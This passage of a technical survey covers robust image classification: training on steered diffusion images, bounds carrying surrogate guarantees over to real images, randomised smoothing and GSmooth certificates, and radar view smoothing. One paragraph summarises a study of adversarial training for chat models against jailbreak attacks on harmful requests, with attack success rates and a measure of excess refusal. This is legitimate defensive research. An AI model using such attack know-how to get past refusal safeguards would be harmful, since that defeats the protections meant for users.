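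LANCE doesn't choose its edits by loss, so for a fairer comparison Sivakumar and colleagues also tested a version that kept whichever edit gave the proxy classifier the highest loss. The images from their own method were still harder on most datasets after one round, and far harder after three. All three rounds of their method took 1.68 minutes on a graphics card, while LANCE's single round took 19.35 minutes. Much of that difference probably comes from LANCE having to invert each photograph and try several editing strengths.

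A classifier's failure is easier to trace to one change with LANCE than with Goldilocks. When LANCE changes a husky to a schnauzer and the classifier no longer recognises a dog sled, the breed is very likely the reason. A Goldilocks image differs from the source photograph in nearly everything. The human checks also suggest that LANCE keeps the label more reliably, though they used different questions and small samples.

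Both methods only test models. Sivakumar and colleagues report no retraining on their images, so there is no evidence yet on whether it would help. Computing time would be one obstacle. At 1.68 minutes per image, a single pass over ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs would take about four years on one graphics card, and the images would be hard for an earlier version of the classifier.

### Training on steered images

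Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, combined a caption search with retraining. Their search used gradients, but the loss can't be differentiated with respect to discrete words, so they searched over the embeddings of made-up words. To protect the label, they kept the labelled animal's pixels fixed and let the generator redraw only the rest of the image. The search could still raise the loss by adding a different animal, such as an elephant next to a giraffe. They then switched from maximising the loss to maximising the classifier's uncertainty, which rewards such additions less.

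In one experiment by Yeo and colleagues, the training photographs showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, while the test included all four combinations of bird and background. Searching only for images with high loss produced strange visual styles that caused misclassifications but had little to do with the test, and they weren't useful for training. When the researchers also steered the images towards a description or a few unlabelled examples of the test conditions, the search produced waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The classifier then needed fewer generated images to improve.

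The largest recent experiment also uses uncertainty. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) train a classifier entirely on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Whenever its accuracy on real validation photographs stops improving, they generate more images, steering them to increase the classifier's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its prediction. For two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when the probabilities are equal and 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%. They calculate the entropy on x̂₀, the estimate of the finished image available at every step, so they don't have to differentiate through the whole chain of steps. With steering, each image takes 1.82 times as long to generate.

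They tested the classifiers on real ImageNet photographs and on three harder collections. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. The scores are percentages:

| Training images | Number | ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.3 million | 82.6 | 32.5 | 44.6 | 29.4 |
| Unsteered, from earlier work | 64 million | 54.0 | 32.4 | 52.5 | 9.4 |
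| Steered | 9.1 million | 55.1 | 36.0 | 57.2 | 13.4 |

Steering greatly reduces the amount of training data needed. With the same classifier and length of training, 640,000 steered images gave better accuracy on ImageNet than 13 million unsteered ones. But training on steered images is still less accurate than training on real photographs, by 27.5 points on ordinary images and 16 on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A.

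Askari-Hemmat and colleagues emphasise that their classifier does better on sketches and renditions than one trained on photographs. Even without steering, a classifier trained on generated images matches the one trained on photographs on sketches and beats it by 7.9 points on renditions, perhaps because the generator learned from many drawings and paintings. Steering adds 3.6 points on sketches and 4.7 on renditions. The researchers didn't add steered images to a set of real photographs, which most people who want a more robust classifier would try first.

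They also found that accuracy rose with the strength of the steering up to a point and then fell, probably because the most uncertain images include harmful outliers. Selecting the most uncertain images from a large unsteered pool had the same effect, so the problem isn't specific to gradients. Which images are difficult also changes during training. Steered pictures of school buses had odd colours early on, and unusual shapes and viewpoints later. Images that the classifier got wrong when they were added to the training set had been easier for it earlier in training, which is a reason to keep generating new ones.

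Matching the generator to the task may matter more than generating difficult images. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (Resmini, Lomurno and colleagues, 2025) used detailed captions and adapted the diffusion model to each dataset, without searching for hard images. On ten benchmarks, classifiers trained only on the generated images did about as well as those trained on real images, and in several cases better. The datasets differ from those of Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable. The generated images are meant to replace real photographs in training, but adapting the generator still requires those photographs.

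*Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation (2025)* describes two common failures when the prompt is only a class name. The generator may produce the wrong kind of object if the word has several meanings, and the visual style may not match the real data. Giving the generator a real training image along with the class name reduces both failures. The Goldilocks captions also start from class names, but the high accuracy on unedited captions suggests that neither failure was common there.

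### Diffusion models as a source of extra data

Diffusion images are also important in ordinary adversarial training, where they serve as additional starting images. PGD then searches the usual norm ball around each one. The generator isn't a surrogate here, because the search never uses it to make an object larger or change its material.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, measured the benefit of diffusion images on ImageNet, with attacks limited to changing each pixel by 4/255. For one network, adding four million of these images raised accuracy under attack from 49.4% to 54.3%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs from 71.9% to 74.4%. Also training the classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model raised both accuracies by about two more points. These are clear gains on real photographs, but the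 robustness they show is to faint pixel changes. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, so the images do not appear to need to be difficult to improve training.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to language models, training chat models to refuse harmful requests however people phrase them. A fixed set of training requests covers few of the possible wordings, so the method draws varied examples from a text diffusion model that approximates the distribution of requests. An inner search then perturbs the numbers that represent each request's words, and the outer step trains the model to refuse. Another term in the loss keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's. For Llama 3 8B, at least one of five attacks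 could elicit 36% of the test behaviours, compared with 77% for the best earlier defence. Almost all of that improvement comes from one attack, which, much like the training, draws its requests from a diffusion model; the earlier defence did about as well against the other four. On a test of excessive refusal, the trained model complied with 46% of requests, compared with 66% for the original.

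## What a guarantee about the surrogate says about real images

A classifier can be robust to every change a surrogate makes and still fail on real photographs. How much of its robustness carries over depends on how closely the surrogate's images match the real ones and how much the classifier's loss can differ between similar images. A simple bound combines these two factors.

### From the surrogate's worst loss to the real one

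Write ℓ(u) for the loss L(f(u; θ), y) on an image u, and suppose that

‖F(x, δ) − T(α + δ)‖ ≤ η for every allowed change δ

|ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)| ≤ K · ‖u − v‖ for all images u and v

The first condition keeps the surrogate's image within η of the true one. The second lets the loss change by at most K per unit of image distance. So for every allowed δ,

ℓ(T(α + δ)) ≤ ℓ(F(x, δ)) + Kη ≤ max over δ′ of ℓ(F(x, δ′)) + Kη

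The right-hand side doesn't depend on δ, so it also bounds the worst real loss. If the worst surrogate loss is 0.3, K is 0.5 and η is 0.4, the real loss is at most 0.5. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, that probability is at least e^−0.5, or about 0.61. This is more than half, so the classifier is right on every allowed real change.

The bound fails if the surrogate misses some real changes. For each real changed image, a learned perturbation set needs an allowed code that produces an image within η of it. If the codes cover fog and snow but not water on the lens, the bound doesn't apply to a photograph taken through a wet lens.

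The bound also fails if the search misses the worst case. It requires the maximum loss, but PGD returns the highest loss it found, which may be lower. If PGD found a loss of 0.3 but some other change gives 0.9, the correct limit is 1.1, and the probability of the right label could fall to 0.33.

Finally, η has to be the largest error, but researchers usually measure the average error. With an average error, the guarantee holds only on average. For randomly drawn changes, the mean real loss is at most the mean surrogate loss plus K times the mean distance. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) similarly certifies average accuracy when the average distance the images move is limited. It uses predefined distances and leaves changes such as weather to future work.

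### An error of 0.005 in practice

For the learned CIFAR-10 corruptions of Wong and Kolter, the best codes have a mean squared error of about 0.005 per pixel value. With values between 0 and 1, a typical pixel value is off by about 0.07, or 18 brightness steps. Over the whole image, the L2 distance is √(0.005 × 3,072), or about 3.9, while tests of L2 robustness commonly use a radius of 0.5. These figures come from an average, so the largest error over all images and corruptions must be greater.

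The surrogate can still be useful for training. The bound assumes that the error points in the direction that harms the classifier most, while much of the real error may be lost detail that doesn't affect the classifier. Wong and Kolter's classifiers did improve on real corruptions. But an error of 3.9 is far too large to extend a guarantee from the decoder's images to real images.

### Accurate images with wrong gradients

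Suppose a surrogate reproduces one pixel's brightness with a small ripple:

F(δ) = T(δ) + η · sin(δ/η²)

The ripple shifts the output by at most η. Its derivative is cos(δ/η²)/η, which can be as large as 1/η, so a smaller error can come with a worse gradient. In the example of the square, the edge pixels brighten at a rate of 0.3 as the side grows. With η = 0.01, the images are accurate to within three brightness steps, but the surrogate's derivative swings between about −99.7 and 100.3, so its sign is almost useless to a search.

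The transfer bound holds even when the surrogate's gradients are bad, because it uses only the surrogate's outputs. But bad gradients weaken PGD's search, so training uses easier images and the worst loss PGD finds is more likely to be too low.

Sampling search and finite differences with a large enough step both avoid the problem. Comparing the outputs at δ + h and δ − h gives a slope with an error of at most η/h, or 0.02 for h = 0.5. The ripple is an extreme case because it needs very sharp curvature. If the true process and the surrogate both curve only gently as δ changes, a small error in the images implies a small error in the gradient.

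### Randomised smoothing

Ordinary networks have no useful K, since faint pixel changes can raise their loss enormously. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a known limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and predict the label that the base classifier returns most often for the noisy copies. If that label has probability p > ½, the prediction stays the same for every change with an L2 size below

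R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. At σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32 and p = 0.99 gives 0.58.

Adding δ to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that return the label with probability p on the original cloud, the one whose probability drops most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. Just beyond R it drops below one half, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

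Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network either. The program counts votes over random copies and uses a lower confidence limit, so the certificate is correct with high probability rather than certainty. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, where certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with at least the given radius:

| Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
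|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of image distance, so the transfer bound applies directly. If every image the surrogate can produce has a certified radius larger than η, the classifier is also right on every real image within η of one of them. For the learned corruptions, that radius would have to exceed 3.9. Even 100,000 unanimous votes, at 99.9% confidence, certify a radius of only 3.8σ, so σ would have to be more than 1. The noise's standard deviation would then exceed the whole range from black to white, and small CIFAR-10 images tolerate less noise than ImageNet photographs.

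*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security, describes the guarantee as covering additive perturbations. Growing the square by four pixels is an L2 change of 7.96, which is too large to certify in practice by adding noise to the pixels, though adding noise to the change itself might work.

### GSmooth

To certify a classifier against shifts, the program shifts the picture by random amounts, classifies each version and takes a vote. If somebody has already shifted the picture by ξ, a further shift of θ moves the original by ξ + θ. The earlier shift moves only the centre of the noise, so the usual formula gives a certified radius in pixels of shift. The same method works for Gaussian blur, because two blurs in a row make one stronger blur.

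Pixelation and zoom blur have no rule for combining two changes into one. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) certifies them through a surrogate network. It describes them as lacking closed-form expressions, although exact programs for them exist.

Their surrogate has the form

F(x, δ) = H(Aδ + b + E(x))

The network E encodes the image, a matrix A and a vector b encode the change, and the network H turns the sum of the two encodings into a picture. Hao and colleagues train this surrogate on randomly corrupted images. The smoothed classifier then draws a random change with standard deviation σ₁ and adds separate noise with standard deviation σ₂ to every number in the sum.

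If the top label's probability is at least p₁ and the runner-up's is at most p₂, the prediction holds for every change with ‖δ‖ ≤ R, where

R = (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) / 2M

M = max over δ of √(1/σ₁² + ‖J(δ) − A‖²/σ₂²)

J(δ) is the rate at which the encoding of the changed image, E(F(x, δ)), moves as δ changes. A is the rate at which the sum moves when the network receives the same change as a parameter. If the two rates match, changing the image has the same effect as adding to the parameter, so M is 1/σ₁ and the formula is the one for ordinary smoothing. Otherwise, the second noise has to cover the difference between the rates.

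Suppose both noise levels are 0.25, p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.01. With a perfect match, M is 4 and R is 0.58. A mismatch of size 2 raises M to 8.9 and cuts R to 0.26. More noise of the second kind would lower M but make the images harder to classify. For rotational blur on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy ranged from 16.1% to 48.4% depending on the two noise levels.

The proof bounds how fast the vote share can fall as δ grows. It rewrites the derivative with respect to the change as a derivative with respect to the noise, then uses integration by parts to move that derivative from the classifier to the noise's smooth density. The second noise is needed because a change described by one or two numbers can't account for every way the encoding moves.

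The calculation of M is less reliable than the theorem. Hao and colleagues search for the maximum mismatch over a grid of changes, using an iterative method to find its size at each one. As with the transfer bound, this search can miss the worst case. The grid may skip a narrow peak, which would make M too small and the certified radius too large.

### How GSmooth treats the network's error

The theorem applies to changes made by the surrogate. For real changes, Hao and colleagues state that the radius is more than R(1 − cε) if the surrogate's images are always within a small enough ε of the real images. The constant c depends on derivatives of the surrogate's layers but not on the classifier.

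The proof has a gap, which the ripple illustrates. It compares the gradient of the vote share along the surrogate's change with the gradient along the real change, and writes the difference as the image error times a second derivative. But by the chain rule, one gradient contains ∂F/∂δ and the other ∂T/∂δ, and the proof omits the difference between these derivatives, which can be large even when the images are close. The stated correction therefore doesn't follow from small image errors alone.

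The second noise offers a repair that needs no gradients of the real process. Suppose E changes by at most κ per unit of image distance, and the surrogate returns the original picture when δ is zero. An image error of ε then shifts the sum by at most κε. Because of the noise in that layer, Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability changes by at most κε/σ₂. Dividing by M converts this into a loss of radius:

real radius ≥ R − κε/(σ₂M)

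In the example with R = 0.26, κ = 1 and ε = 0.5 would remove 0.22, leaving only about 0.04. This reduction doesn't shrink with R, so it matters most for images the classifier is unsure about. Hao and colleagues write that the error's effect can be ignored in practice, and that their results include their own correction. They report no values for ε or c, though they could have measured ε directly by running the real corruption programs.

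The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for GSmooth and TSS, an earlier smoothing method that needs a separate analysis for each kind of change. The last two columns give accuracy under a PGD attack on the change.

| Change | Certified, GSmooth | Certified, TSS | Attacked, GSmooth | Attacked, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 67.4 | 63.6 | 68.1 | 3.4 |
| Shift | 82.2 | 80.8 | 87.5 | 4.2 |
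| Brightness and contrast | 82.5 | 82.4 | 85.9 | 9.6 |
| Rotation up to 10° | 65.6 | 70.6 | 68.4 | 65.4 |
| Rotational blur | 39.7 | none | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Defocus blur | 25.0 | none | 25.5 | 16.6 |
| Pixelation | 45.3 | none | 49.2 | 38.2 |

GSmooth matches or slightly beats TSS on the simple changes but does worse on rotation, for which TSS has a more careful bound. GSmooth was the first smoothing method to certify the last three changes. Accuracy under attack is at most 5.3 points above certified accuracy, so the certificates aren't very loose.

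GSmooth has the smallest practical benefit on the image changes where it is most novel. Under attack, it beats the ordinary network by 65 to 83 points on the first three changes, but by only 9 to 12 points on the last three. Certified accuracy on the last three is 87% to 96% for handwritten digits and 13% to 30% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On randomly generated corruptions from CIFAR-10-C, GSmooth leads TSS by 0.2 to 1.9 points. None of the tests involves changes learned from real photographs, for which ε would be harder to calculate.

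### Certificates that need the original photograph

A deployed classifier receives only the foggy photograph, without the clear original or a code for the fog. GSmooth handles this by analysing the effect of its random changes on an already changed picture. Wong and Kolter's smoothing instead requires the clear picture x. Their program decodes random codes into corrupted versions of x, and the certificate allows the centre of those codes to move while x stays the same. If the input is already foggy, the program adds random corruptions on top of the fog, and the certificate doesn't cover the resulting vote. VIAT's viewpoint certificate likewise depends on a stored 3D model of the object.

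The method of Niazi and colleagues, which shapes noise using the differences among nearby real images, has the same limitation. Its certificate assumes that the noise stays as it was set for the original image x, but a deployed system given a changed image z would look up the neighbours of z and so use different noise.

Their certified region is an ellipsoid whose axes follow the directions in which the 500 nearest neighbours vary. They count 100 votes per image, so even a unanimous vote certifies only 1.5σ, which at σ = 1 is 1.5 standard deviations of the neighbours. But 500 neighbours can vary in 499 independent directions, so a typical neighbour is roughly √499, or 22, standard deviations away. The region therefore reaches at most about a fifteenth of the way to a typical real neighbour. It also contains only exact combinations of those directions, and a new photograph will nearly always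 differ in some other direction too.

In the reported classification accuracies, an image counts as certified at any positive radius. In a face-segmentation task, the radius is fixed at about 0.67σ. At σ = 0.5, the method correctly certifies 84.27% of pixels, compared with 26.87% for equal noise in all directions. Because the same σ means different amounts of noise for the two methods, Niazi and colleagues also compared them at matched noise sizes, and the results suggest that restricting the directions is an important part of the gain. They warn that the method suits aligned face photographs better than ordinary ones, where a small movement of the object can change many pixels.

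### Smoothing radar images over synthesised views

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces pixel noise with changes of viewpoint. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images from radio echoes, and the system records the angles it observed the target from. The paper's generator encodes a radar image as a 3D grid of features and renders it from a new angle. A diffusion model then turns the rendering into a radar image. The defence draws random angles, classifies each synthesised view and takes a majority vote.

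They tested it on images of ten kinds of military vehicle. OTSA and SMGAA are attacks that alter the pattern of radar reflections in physically plausible ways. The scores are accuracy in percent:

| Images | No defence | Pixel noise, σ = 0.002 | One view | Ten views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 90.00 | 99.45 | 85.09 | 94.72 |
| PGD, limit 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.36 | 94.18 |
| OTSA, three reflectors | 30.51 | 27.64 | 75.27 | 85.63 |
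| SMGAA, three reflectors | 27.68 | 23.27 | 81.09 | 92.72 |

The gains under attack are very large, but the attacks targeted the classifier without its defence. The generator redraws the picture and probably removes the perturbation. An attacker who knows about the generator could look for changes that survive it, and Brignac and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. The comparison with pixel noise also looks weak. Raising σ to 0.01 cuts accuracy on unattacked images to 28.91%, which suggests that the classifier was never trained on noisy images, although smoothing normally requires it. Oddly, noise of half a brightness step raises accuracy on unattacked images by nine points.

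Semantic smoothing comes with no certificate, despite its name. Ten votes would be too few to certify a label, because even if all ten agree, the lower 99.9% confidence limit on the label's true share is 50.1%, barely a majority. A certificate for viewpoints would also need a rule for what happens when the generator starts from an image taken at a different angle. GSmooth solves the corresponding problem for blur.

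### Covering every change and measuring the error

Formal verification removes the risk that a search misses the worst case, because it covers all the changes. Wu and colleagues do this for codes, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a similar benchmark that joins a digit classifier to a learned model of shear. Such a proof still covers only the generator's images. One could account for the surrogate's error by letting every pixel of the generated image vary by the largest observed error. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, that allowance would have to be at least 0.07, more than twice the usual limit of 8/255, and the proof would have to cover it for every code.

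*Abstract Rendering* (2025) handles camera movement in scenes made of Gaussian splats. It calculates lower and upper limits for each pixel that hold for every camera pose in a continuous range. A verifier could then check a classifier on every image between the limits. The method works on scenes with more than 750,000 splats and is 2 to 14 times faster than the only earlier method, which was for meshes.

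However, setting limits for each pixel separately can be loose. If the side of the square varies between 16 and 24 pixels, each of the 320 pixels in the ring between the smallest and largest squares can be 0.2 or 0.8. The limits also allow striped or checkered rings, which no square produces, and a classifier may fail on those.

*QuantileGS* (2026) addresses the error itself by applying conformal prediction to the colours of synthesised views. Conformal methods use held-out real examples to set an error limit that will hold for a stated share of new cases. This limit could serve as η in the transfer bound, with a known failure rate. But that rate applies only to views drawn in the same way as the held-out ones. An adversarial search selects views for their high loss, and these may well be among the few where the rendering is wrong.
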